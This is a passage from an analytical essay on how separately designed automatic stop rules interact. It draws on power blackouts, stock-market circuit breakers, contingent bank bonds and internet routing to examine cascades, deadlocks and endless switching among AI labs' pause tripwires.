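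The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 spread through rising voltage instead. Many generators help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. If the voltage gets too high, a generator disconnects to protect itself. It then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next generator disconnects.

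ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the timing of the main steps. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection switched off a transformer near Granada, which removed 355 megawatts. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 megawatts across several provinces began disconnecting a second later. Within half a minute of the Granada disconnection, the Spanish and Portuguese grids had lost their connections to the rest of Europe and collapsed.

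This time, some plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's report. Others disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had already called for a review of these settings to prevent "incorrect" disconnections.

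Even full compliance with the rules would have left very little room for error. Spanish rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A generator with the lower limit could therefore follow its rule and still disconnect as the grid reached its highest permitted voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors.

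The emergency systems worked as designed but could not stop the cascade, which was driven by high voltage. They mainly protect against a shortage of power, by cutting off customers when the frequency falls. Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand, and they had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the voltage was too low.

AI labs have much more time. A week after OpenAI announced the Astra pause, Anthropic publicly explained why it would not pause its most capable models. A week is long enough to phone the other lab and ask what it found. Labs would have less time if they connected automatic triggers to one another.

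### Are such failures normal?

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to fail in this way. Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that his theory depends on two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning inevitable, and concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

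Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Dulac and colleagues cite a Michigan reactor that partly melted down in 1966 after a piece of metal added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant.

An extra tripwire can have a similar effect. Suppose a very cautious Lab F, which stops as soon as any other lab does, joins the group of five labs in which the cascade ended at one. When Lab A stops, Lab F follows, and those two stops are enough to trigger Labs B and C, then D and E. Lab F's tripwire makes it safer by its own standards, but it also allows Lab A's stop to spread to the other labs again.

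Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grid management and firefighting teams, and credited habits such as putting safety first, learning from near misses and having backups. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied nuclear false alarms, summarising their view that well-designed organisations can make up for human weaknesses and act more rationally than individuals.

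Dulac and colleagues think both sides overreach. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because it is not tightly coupled. Controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. The organisations in these studies also understood their technology almost completely. But they also think Perrow was too pessimistic in treating backups as the only way to improve safety, since engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its links. Safety measures such as a ship's lifeboats can be provided without predicting every way an accident might happen.

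This middle position fits AI tripwires best. The links between labs are complex, because they run through rivals' motives, shared testers and governments, but so far they are not tight. Perez argues that failure in tightly coupled AI systems should count as normal, though the argument is about networks of AI agents rather than the rules of different labs. Labs would find it hard to copy the habits of high-reliability organisations in full, because they have had only a handful of serious stops and replace their models several times a year, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew can practise thousands of landings with much the same equipment.

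### What a cascade of pauses would cost

Unlike a blackout, which does damage immediately, a pause in training leaves existing models running, and many people in the industry want development to slow down anyway. A cascade can even make pausing less of a competitive disadvantage. A lab that stops alone for six weeks falls six weeks behind its rivals, but it loses no ground to them if they all stop for the same six weeks.

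The labs that follow may also be right to stop. Suppose there is a 29 percent chance that Lab A's alarm is real, as in the earlier example of a single trigger, and that any danger in Lab A's model has a 50 percent chance of also being in Lab B's. The chance that Lab B's model is dangerous is then about 15 percent. If a pause would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile for Lab B as long as the harm would be at least seven times as bad as the pause. A delay of a few weeks is easily justified if the danger is an attack that could kill thousands of people. It may not be if the two models have little in common, because Lab B's model is then less likely to share the danger.

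Cascades do more harm when they interrupt defensive work. The US government's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos from cyber defenders, and the first to regain access waited two weeks. Meanwhile, they could turn to other companies' models. If several labs had withdrawn their models at once, the defenders would have had fewer substitutes, while attackers could have kept using any capable model they had already downloaded. A later withdrawal in a cascade could therefore do more damage than the first. A pause in training can cause similar but milder harm by delaying safety research. Some of OpenAI's safety work was among the jobs waiting for secure systems in August.

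Restarting can also take far longer than stopping. METR spent three weeks testing one of Anthropic's monitoring systems by attacking it. If five stopped labs each needed a three-week test from the same team, the last would wait twelve weeks for its test to begin. In the 2003 blackout, power failed within minutes, but parts of the United States had none for two days.

The most lasting harm may be lost trust in later alarms. In the earlier example of ten independent triggers, a party that reacts only to its own trigger would stop by mistake about once in 50 years. If any one alarm stops all ten parties, each would stop by mistake about once every five and a half years, and about nine in ten of those stops would start with another party's alarm. Mengesha warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. A lab that relaxed its standards would be more likely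 to miss a real danger, and rivals with a clause like OpenAI's could cite its weaker safeguards as a reason to loosen their own.

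## What trading halts show about uncoordinated automatic stops

Stock markets offer the best data on automatic triggers designed by separate bodies. Exchanges, regulators and trading firms each set their own rules for when to stop trading. Computers carry out most of those rules within seconds, and every trade leaves a record of its time and price. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that US regulators studying the crash of May 6, 2010, collected data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day, along with the best quotes on each exchange for every millisecond. Outsiders who study AI pauses must rely mostly on company posts and press reports.

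The standard trigger for a trading halt is a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move by a set amount. The halt gives buyers time to notice that prices have dropped and decide whether the drop makes sense. A circuit breaker can cover one stock, one exchange or the whole market.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, with investors already worried about Greek debt, US stock and futures prices fell more than 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the final report, in which the agencies traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies.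 To protect itself against falling prices, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. But volume was a poor signal of how much the market could absorb. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, the program would try to sell 2,700, even if no new long-term buyer had arrived. Investigators found a similar pattern just before the low point, when high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

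Other firms bought the falling futures and sold the matching stocks, which carried the fall into the stock market. A trader in London was also spoofing E-mini futures that day, placing orders he meant to cancel.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remain, under 1 percent of the morning's level, and the futures exchange pauses trading |
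| 2:45:33 | Futures trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
| 2:46:10 | The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slows trading in the consulting firm Accenture |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture, worth about $40 a share that morning, trades at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price, and most stocks have recovered |

The five-second pause came from Stop Logic, an automatic trigger at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If CME's computers find that a trade would start a chain of these orders that moved the E-mini more than 6 points, they pause trading before the chain starts. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

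One recovery right after a pause is limited evidence that the pause worked. A trigger that fires when prices are at their most extreme will often come just before a rebound, even if it does nothing. The market also didn't return fully to normal. The gap between buying and selling prices soon narrowed, but the number of orders waiting to trade stayed much lower than before, according to FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*.

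### When one exchange slowed down and the others did not

Many exchanges traded the same stocks, each with its own rules. When a stock moved too fast on the NYSE, the exchange slowed trading in it so that more buyers could arrive. The other exchanges didn't have to slow down too, so orders could go to them instead. Accenture's one-cent trade came 104 seconds after the NYSE slowed the stock, according to IFM (2011), an education body for the futures industry. The price was so low because some trading firms met their duty to keep a bid in the market with "stub quotes", placeholder bids that they never expected anyone to accept.

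CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, concluded within days that its markets had worked properly. In a separate account, it pointed out that Accenture, Procter & Gamble and 3M kept falling after futures had turned upward, as orders moved to exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. The company had an obvious interest in finding the fault elsewhere.

CFTC and SEC staff were more cautious in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They treated harm from the mismatch between exchanges as a hypothesis, and noted that others thought the NYSE's slowdown had helped by attracting buyers. About 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 p.m. price, so the severe declines were limited to a minority.

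A second mismatch involved a rule called self-help. An exchange normally had to send an order to whichever exchange offered the best price, but it could bypass an exchange that repeatedly took more than a second to answer. Two exchanges invoked self-help against NYSE Arca shortly before 2:40 p.m. This protected their customers from delays but may have cut them off from buyers. Arca was the main exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like stocks and usually represent a basket of them. ETFs made up about 70 percent of the securities that lost 60 percent or more. The regulators did not claim that self-help had caused those losses.

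The agencies' final report gave considerable weight to automatic pauses that many trading firms had built into their own systems, independently of the exchanges. These systems paused trading if prices moved too far or the data looked wrong, which protected each firm from trading on bad information. Because the firms watched the same prices, many paused at about the same time, and their staff then had to decide whether to return. Some came back with worse prices and others left the market altogether. A firm could reasonably assume that others would keep buying while it checked its data, but that assumption failed when many firms relied on it at once.

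Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders in the E-mini itself responded to falling prices on May 6 much as they had earlier in the week. These 16 accounts handled about a third of trading on the three days before the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, roughly 5 percent of the size of the fund's order. The slower market makers held no more than 1,500. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had recently bought, as prices dropped much further.

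A limit on holdings works rather like a tripwire, because a firm that reaches it stops buying. These limits caused no trouble on ordinary days, when other buyers soon turned up. An outsider who watched the fast traders for those three days would have learned how they behaved, but would not have learned that the same behaviour would leave the market so short of buyers on the fourth day.

The one trigger that could have stopped the whole stock market did not fire, because it required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index and the index fell at most about 9 percent. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading.

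### Halts that hid prices on August 24, 2015

The SEC acted quickly on the mismatch between exchanges. In June 2010, it approved trial circuit breakers for individual stocks, and in 2012 it approved a replacement called "limit up–limit down", according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. Under the new rule, a stock can trade only within a band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange, so a seller can no longer avoid the pause by going to another exchange.

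The rule coordinated halts across exchanges but not across securities. On August 24, 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after falls around the world. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's research note, reports that in the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 and more than two fifths of those in the Nasdaq-100 traded at least 10 percent below the previous day's close. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day. About 85 percent of them were in ETFs, according to an estimate that an SEC commissioner cited in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

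ETFs suffered most because their prices depend on the prices of the securities they hold. Normally, if a fund's shares become cheaper than the stocks it holds, trading firms buy the fund and sell the stocks, which closes the gap. To do that, they need to know what the stocks are worth. That morning, the NYSE's own safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the stocks and other securities that ETFs held.

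Suppose a fund holds 100 stocks in equal amounts. Fifty have opened, down 8 percent on average, and fifty have not. If the remaining stocks open unchanged, the fund should be down 4 percent. If they open 20 percent lower, it should be down 14 percent. A trader who sees the fund down 12 percent can't tell whether it is a bargain or still too expensive, so the safest choice is to wait. With few buyers, the fund keeps falling until it reaches the limit of its own price band and trading in it pauses too. Anyone who planned to use the fund to offset other risks can then no longer do so.

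This could happen without any of these safeguards malfunctioning. The delayed openings removed the information traders needed to price the funds, and the resulting price falls set off the funds' own halts. The triggers were coupled because one trigger's action damaged another's signal. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, said some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

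Missing prices were only part of the problem. InvestmentNews notes that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile, even though its stocks are listed on Nasdaq and so didn't depend on the NYSE's opening. Many investors were trying to sell at once. The exchanges also still differed from one another, and the law-firm summary in National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016) lists their lack of a uniform approach among the topics SEC staff examined. Exchanges later changed the rule so that a paused stock stays paused everywhere until its main exchange reopens it.

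### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on the first trading day of 2016. If an index of 300 large companies fell 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it fell 7 percent, the market closed for the day.

The market hit both limits on the first day, January 4. When trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, the index fell to the second limit in about six minutes. On January 7, the market hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening, resumed trading at 9:57 a.m., and closed for the day about three minutes later. Regulators suspended the breaker from January 8. It had halted trading on two of its four days, as MIT Sloan notes.

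The 15-minute halt apparently did little to calm investors. They knew that the market would close if it fell another two percentage points, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had reason to hurry. According to the abstract of *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility.

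Economists use the term "magnet effect" for the tendency of an approaching trading halt to speed up the price move that triggers it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares the same model market with and without a breaker, and shows how the effect can arise even among investors who understand the rule perfectly.

In the model, the more optimistic investors borrow to buy more stock. While the market is open, they can manage this debt by selling a little whenever the price falls. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to repay their loans before it begins. The more pessimistic investors must then hold the stock, which they will do only at a lower price. Everyone can foresee this, so the price starts to drop before the halt.

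As an invented example, suppose a stock index starts at 100, trading halts at 93, and the pessimists will pay 2 points less than the index would be worth without a circuit breaker.

| Index value without a breaker | Discount for the approaching halt | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 98 | 0.5 | 97.5 |
| 96 | 1.3 | 94.7 |
| 95 | 2 | 93 (trading halts) |

Bad news worth 5 points now sets off a breaker that requires a 7-point fall. Between the second and last rows, the value falls by 3 points but the price falls by 4.5, so the market is 50 percent more volatile just as it nears the halt. On a turbulent day when the value typically moves by about 4 points, the chance of a halt would rise from roughly 8 percent to 21 percent. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) had already shown, in an early version of the model, that having a breaker makes the price more likely to reach the level that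 triggers it.

A circuit breaker can still be worth having, depending on why investors trade. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), it can make investors better off overall by stopping irrational speculation, but it does harm when it stops people who are trading to share risks.

Chen and colleagues found support for the model in market data, but China's four days with the breaker can't show how much of the selling it caused. Hui Chen said the market was going through a major fundamental shock, so prices might have fallen quickly anyway. There is some evidence that the breaker also interacted with China's existing daily limits on how far individual stocks could rise or fall. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, on one measure, the pull of a stock's upper limit became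 six times as strong when the market came within 3 percent of the breaker's threshold. That estimate comes from a small group of stocks that hit their upper limit while the market was collapsing.

### A trigger that depends on its own forecast

The magnet effect changes how quickly a price reaches a trigger. The economists Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang identified a deeper problem in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015). If a trigger is tied to a price that traders set partly by predicting whether the trigger will fire, there may be several consistent prices or none.

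One type of bank bond automatically turns into shares if the bank's share price falls too low. This reduces the bank's debt when it is in trouble. Suppose a bank has 10 shares and one such bond, on which it owes $10. The bond converts if the share price is $5 or less. If it does not convert, the shareholders own whatever is left after the bank pays the $10. If it does, the former bondholder receives some new shares and owns everything together with the existing shareholders.

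| What the bank is worth before paying the bond | New shares on conversion | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 5 | $6.00 | $4.67 | Two |
| $58 | 1 | $4.80 | $5.27 | None |
| $60 | 2 | $5.00 | $5.00 | One |

In the first row, conversion is bad for shareholders. If traders expect no conversion, they pay $6, which is above the trigger, so no conversion happens. If they expect conversion, they pay $4.67, which sets off the trigger. Either expectation makes itself come true, and the bank is equally healthy in both cases, so a rumour could decide which one happens.

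In the second row, conversion benefits shareholders. If traders expect conversion, they pay $5.27 and the trigger doesn't fire. If they don't expect it, they pay $4.80 and the trigger fires. Either expectation turns out to be wrong, so no stable price exists.

Only the last row works properly. At the trigger price of $5, two new shares are worth exactly the $10 the bank owed, so conversion moves no money between the two groups and traders have no reason to price it in. Sundaresan and Wang showed that a trigger of this kind needs such a balance to produce a single equilibrium price in general. Few important triggers could meet that condition, since most are meant to change something people care about.

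### The coordinated halts of March 2020

The strongest evidence for automatic halts comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. By then, a single breaker covered all US stock exchanges. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, they all halt trading for 15 minutes, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. If it reaches 20 percent, they close for the day. The futures exchange halts its stock index contracts at the same time.

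The 7 percent breaker halted US trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. Because the exchanges stopped and reopened together each time, traders could not send orders to a faster exchange, as they had in 2010. The index never reached the 13 percent limit, whereas China's market had fallen straight to its next limit after the first halt. The spacing of the limits may explain part of this difference, because US investors who returned after a halt had 6 percentage points of room before the next one.

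A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts for the SEC and concluded in 2021 that the breaker had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the three levels. Many of its members had helped to design or run the system, so its judgment was not fully independent. The Federal Reserve was also taking emergency measures that month, which makes it hard to tell how much of the calm came from the halts.

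The halts didn't prevent large losses. On March 16, the index reached the limit almost as soon as the market opened, and it ended the day down about 12 percent, a point or so short of the second limit. Three of the four halts came within the first six minutes of trading, leaving little time to observe a magnet effect. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for one in a wider set of nine halts across six countries that month. So many breakers fired together because they were all responding to the same real shock.

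One mismatch remained overnight, when the stock market was closed and futures could fall no more than 5 percent. On some nights that March, futures reached the limit and stayed there, so investors couldn't use them to see how much lower stocks would open. Later that year, CME widened the overnight limit to 7 percent, in line with the first limit for stocks.

### What carries over to AI

Exchanges could coordinate their halts because they all read the same index at the same moment. In 2010 they agreed on whether a price had fallen but disagreed about what to do when it did. AI labs often disagree about whether a triggering event has occurred as well as how to respond. They also don't learn of each other's stops at the same time. Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 became public only in September, whereas every US exchange learns of a market-wide halt almost immediately.

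Markets also have regulators with authority over all the exchanges in a country. The SEC approved the first single-stock breakers about five weeks after the flash crash. No institution has similar power over the leading labs in both the United States and China. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did in 2010 by cancelling trades at prices 60 percent or more away from earlier levels, but nobody can undo the release of a model that people have already downloaded.

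These differences make the success of the March 2020 trading halts a weak argument for linking AI triggers automatically. The failures may be more relevant to AI, since they happened despite all the markets' advantages, but each depends on a mechanism that may not exist among labs.

The rerouting of orders in 2010 has a close parallel in the use of AI models, though not in training. A customer who loses access to one model can often switch to another the same day. The switch does no harm if only the stopped model was dangerous, but if the substitutes can do the same dangerous task with weaker safeguards, the stop may make things worse.

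The trading halts of August 2015 cut off information, and pausing an AI model can do the same. A lab that pauses a model may also stop producing evidence that others rely on. Anthropic's suspension of outside hacking evaluations in the summer of 2026 was a sensible precaution, but a government waiting for the results would have had less evidence just as it had more reason to worry, and it could easily have mistaken the missing results for safe ones.

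A magnet effect among labs would be a rush to start a training run or release a model before an expected stop. No lab is known to have done this, and the incentive depends on what the stop covers. If a government planned to ban new training runs above some size from January but let existing ones finish, a lab could gain by starting in December. It would gain much less if the ban also stopped runs already under way. Labs would also need to predict when they would reach the threshold. They can do this when the threshold is based on computing power, because a company knows how large its next run will be. Most capability thresholds are too vague for anyone to time a rush precisely.

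Sundaresan and Wang's problem would arise for any tripwire based on a forecast. Suppose a lab must pause if a panel of experts puts the chance of a serious accident this year above 10 percent. The experts think the chance is 15 percent if the lab continues and 5 percent if it pauses. If they expect a pause, they answer 5 percent and no pause is required, but if they expect the lab to continue, they answer 15 percent and it must pause. The panel could avoid this by estimating the risk on the assumption that the lab continues. A tripwire based on measured test scores also avoids it, as long as the model's performance doesn't depend on what the testers will do with the result.

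## Deadlock and endless switching between conditional rules

Two parties can also get stuck or keep switching back and forth when each one's tripwire depends on what the other does, even if every test is accurate and both rules look sensible. No two AI labs are known to have done either. The evidence comes from simple logic, and from internet routing and telephone systems, where engineers have long had to combine rules that different people wrote.

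### Three pairs of rules

If 1 stands for a paused lab and 0 for a running lab, the state (1,0) means that Lab A has paused and Lab B is running. Each lab's rule is a function that turns the current state into what that lab must do next. A state is stable if both labs are already doing what their rules require. Two labs have four possible states, so anyone who knows both rules can check each one for stability.

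| Rules | Stable states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab matches the other | (0,0) and (1,1) | History decides which |
| Each lab stops only for its own alarm, and resumes only once the other is running | (0,0) and (1,1) | If their pauses overlap, both stay stopped |
| Lab A copies Lab B, and Lab B does the opposite of Lab A | None | They switch forever |

If each lab's rule is to match the other, the rules don't favour running over pausing. Two labs that are both running can each sincerely promise to pause as soon as the other does, so neither ever pauses. The heads of four leading developers agreed in September 2026 that AI progress should slow down, but that agreement doesn't determine who slows down first.

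The second pair of rules causes no trouble when only Lab A has an alarm, because Lab B is still running and Lab A can restart as soon as it has dealt with the problem. But if Lab B stops a day before Lab A is ready, neither can restart, even if both alarms turn out to be false. The labs could follow these rules for years before finding the flaw. If each paused twice a year for two weeks, at random times, their pauses would overlap in about a quarter of years. An error that affected both labs, such as leaked test answers, would make an overlap much more likely.

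For the last pair, suppose both labs supply models to cyber defenders. Lab B wants defenders always to have at least one model, so it withdraws its own for overdue checks whenever Lab A's is available and restores it whenever Lab A's is not. Lab A treats a withdrawal by Lab B as a warning and copies it. Starting from (0,0), Lab B withdraws its model, giving (0,1), and Lab A follows, giving (1,1). Lab B then restores its model, giving (1,0), and Lab A does the same, returning them to (0,0). If each step takes a week, defenders have no model for one week in every four.

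### Rules that respond in the same direction

The endless switching comes from Lab B's reversal. If every lab's rule instead responds only in the same direction, so that another lab's pause is never a reason to resume, at least one stable state always exists. This follows from a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1955. To see why, suppose every lab starts out running and stops if its rule requires it to. Each stop can only give the others more reason to stop, so no lab that has stopped will have to restart. Five labs can make at most five stops, so the process must end in a stable state. The same argument works in reverse if every lab starts out paused.

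The same rules can lead to different stable states depending on whether the labs start out all running or all paused. Suppose five labs pause when at least 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 of the others, respectively, have paused, and resume when the number falls below that threshold. If all five are running, they keep running because no threshold has been met. If a shared false alarm stops all five, they stay paused even after everyone knows the alarm was false, because each lab still has four others paused, which is enough to meet every threshold.

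One lab then has to break its own rule, and the outcome depends on which lab does. If Lab A, which is the easiest to stop with a threshold of 1, restarts and keeps going, Lab E sees only three other labs paused instead of four, so it restarts too. Labs D, C and B then restart in turn. If Lab E, which is the hardest to stop, restarts first, each of the others still sees three paused labs, which is enough to keep it stopped, and Lab E's own rule soon requires it to stop again.

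Labs can also fail to reach a stable state even when one exists. Suppose each of two labs copies what the other is doing, and Lab A is running while Lab B has paused. If both react at once, Lab A pauses and Lab B restarts, and they swap places again each time they both react at once. More generally, Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015) proved in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* that if each party's rule depends only on what the others did recently, and there are at least two stable states, then some timing of their reactions keeps them switching forever.

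The theorem shows that endless switching is possible, but not that it is likely. If each lab had an independent 50 percent chance of reacting each week, the pair would settle as soon as only one of them reacted, and the chance that they were still unsettled after five weeks would be about 3 percent. Labs that both reviewed their position on the first of every month would be more likely to keep switching, because they would react at the same time.

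A longer memory can also end the switching. In an example from Jaggard and colleagues, one party copies the other, which remembers a certain change forever. Similarly, Lab B could copy Lab A, while Lab A would stay paused for good once it had seen Lab B go from running to paused. The pair would always settle, but one false alarm at Lab B could stop both labs permanently.

### Waiting for a lead to shrink

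Among the leading labs' published rules, Anthropic's comes closest to making one company's restart depend on another's progress. As described earlier, a clear lead obliges Anthropic to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it can't make the argument, a simple formula gives the length of the delay:

waiting time = (lead − tolerated lead) ÷ rival's speed

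A speed of 1 means the rival makes one month of normal progress each month. Suppose the leader is 10 months ahead, regards a lead of 4 months or less as no longer significant, and makes no progress while it waits.

| What the rival does | Rival's speed | Leader's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Works twice as fast as normal | 2 | 3 months |
| Works at normal speed | 1 | 6 months |
| Works at half speed | 0.5 | 12 months |
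| Pauses | 0 | No end |

These numbers are invented, and Anthropic does not define a significant lead in months. Amodei has said that the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so with a tolerance of four months the duty to delay would seldom apply. If the leader continued research at a quarter of normal speed, the gap would shrink by only 0.75 months each month, and the 6-month wait would become 8 months.

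A cautious rival gives the leader more time to make its model safe. If the rival has paused, the leader can restart only when its safety argument is complete. Suppose the argument takes nine months. The leader would also wait the full nine months if the rival were working at half speed, but if the rival were working at normal speed, the leader might restart after six months with the argument unfinished.

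With several competitors, the leader waits indefinitely only if all of them stop. Suppose Lab C is 16 months behind the paused leader and keeps working at normal speed. Its progress determines when the wait ends, because after a year it will be within 4 months of the leader, which can then restart even if its closest rival is still paused.

Two labs that both adopted Anthropic's wording would probably not deadlock. The follower has to match its competitors' safeguards only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, and the leader is waiting because it can't make one. Both would be stuck only if they disagreed about how strong the leader's argument was and about how close the follower was to a highly capable model of its own, which could happen but would take two mistakes at once.

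A mutual wait is more plausible if the rival follows a different rule, such as resuming only after the leader does. Even then, as in any shared pause, the leader keeps its lead and gains time for safety work. The downside depends mainly on what the models could have done in the meantime and whether the safety work can continue while both labs are stopped.

The same kind of rule can also cause repeated stops. If the leader normally works 1.5 times as fast as its rival, it will pull ahead again after each restart. To keep its lead at four months, it would have to pause for a third of the time. Its staff would presumably look for a steadier arrangement, such as working more slowly all the time.

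*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes deliberately linking developers' pauses. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause, and other developers would pause work on similar models. They would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Developers would not get stuck waiting for each other to restart, because restarting depends on safety rather than on who goes first.

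One lab could still end up waiting on another. Under the proposal, the developers would also stop publishing related research. If Lab B needed Lab A's findings to tell whether its own model had the same problem, Lab B's restart would depend on what Lab A was willing to share. Alaga and Schuett also don't specify how similar two models must be, which could determine whether a failed test stops one other project or most of the industry.

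### Internet routes that never settle

Internet routing is a much larger example of separately written rules that depend on one another. Companies, universities and other institutions independently run the thousands of networks that make up the Internet, and these networks find routes with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces the route it uses to reach a destination, and its neighbours choose among the routes they receive. Operators set their own preferences, often for commercial reasons, and don't have to reveal them.

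Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, showed that such preferences sometimes have no stable outcome. In a simplified version of their example, Networks 1, 2 and 3 form a ring around a destination. Each has a direct link to the destination but prefers to go through the next network in the ring (1 through 2, 2 through 3, and 3 through 1) if that network is using its direct link.

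Suppose Network 1 uses its direct link. Network 3 then goes through Network 1. Since Network 3 has given up its direct link, Network 2 can't go through Network 3 and has to use its own direct link. But now Network 1 can go through Network 2, which it prefers, so it gives up its direct link, contradicting the starting assumption. Every other starting point leads to a similar contradiction.

Each network in this ring does the reverse of its neighbour, as Lab B did the reverse of Lab A. When each party in a ring either copies or reverses the next one, the ring has two stable states if the number of reversals is even and none if it is odd. The three networks have three reversals and the labs serving cyber defenders had one, so neither arrangement has a stable state.

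A group of rules can also work well until something breaks. Griffin and colleagues describe four networks that have exactly one stable arrangement, but none if a single link fails. Checking the rules only under normal conditions would miss this problem. The AI equivalent might be a group of labs that behave predictably until one of them leaves the market or loses its main testing company.

Finding out whether a large network has a stable arrangement is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty mostly disappears for AI labs because there are so few of them. Ten labs that can each be running or paused have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A computer can check these almost instantly, but learning what each lab would really do is much harder.

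Slowing everyone's reactions doesn't stop the switching either. Network operators can temporarily ignore a route that keeps changing, but Griffin and colleagues point out that this only makes the switching run in "slow motion" and gives operators little help in finding the cause. If two labs had rules with no stable state, a minimum pause of 30 days would only make them switch less often.

### A repaired link that nobody goes back to

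Networks can also settle into a stable arrangement that nobody intended. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes a company that buys a main link from one provider and a backup link from another. The backup provider has agreed to use its link only if it has no other route to the company. The backup provider buys service from a larger network, which exchanges traffic with the main provider as an equal partner.

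Normally, traffic for the company travels over the main link, even when it comes from the backup provider. Then the main link fails, and the following happens:

1. The backup provider starts using the backup link and announces this route to the larger network, which starts using it too.
2. Engineers repair the main link, and the main provider announces it again.
3. The larger network keeps using the backup route, because that route came from a paying customer and its operator prefers customers' routes to partners' routes.
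4. The backup provider never hears that the main link is working again, so it also stays on the backup route.

Everyone has followed a reasonable policy and the original fault is gone, but to restore the intended route, the company has to cut the backup link while it is carrying traffic. If it has two backup providers, it may have to cut both links at the same time, although only one is in use. Griffin and Huston stress that no single operator knows enough about the others' settings to identify the cause. They also warn that an attacker could cause a much longer disruption by briefly interrupting the main link.

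Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Multiple Converged States of Network Configurations*, proved that in their model every network with more than one stable arrangement has this weakness. A brief failure of some link, or set of links, can move the network to a different arrangement. Engineers can therefore test for the problem by switching each link off and on in turn and checking whether the original routes return. The test is reliable if one link is enough to cause the change, which the researchers think is usually the case.

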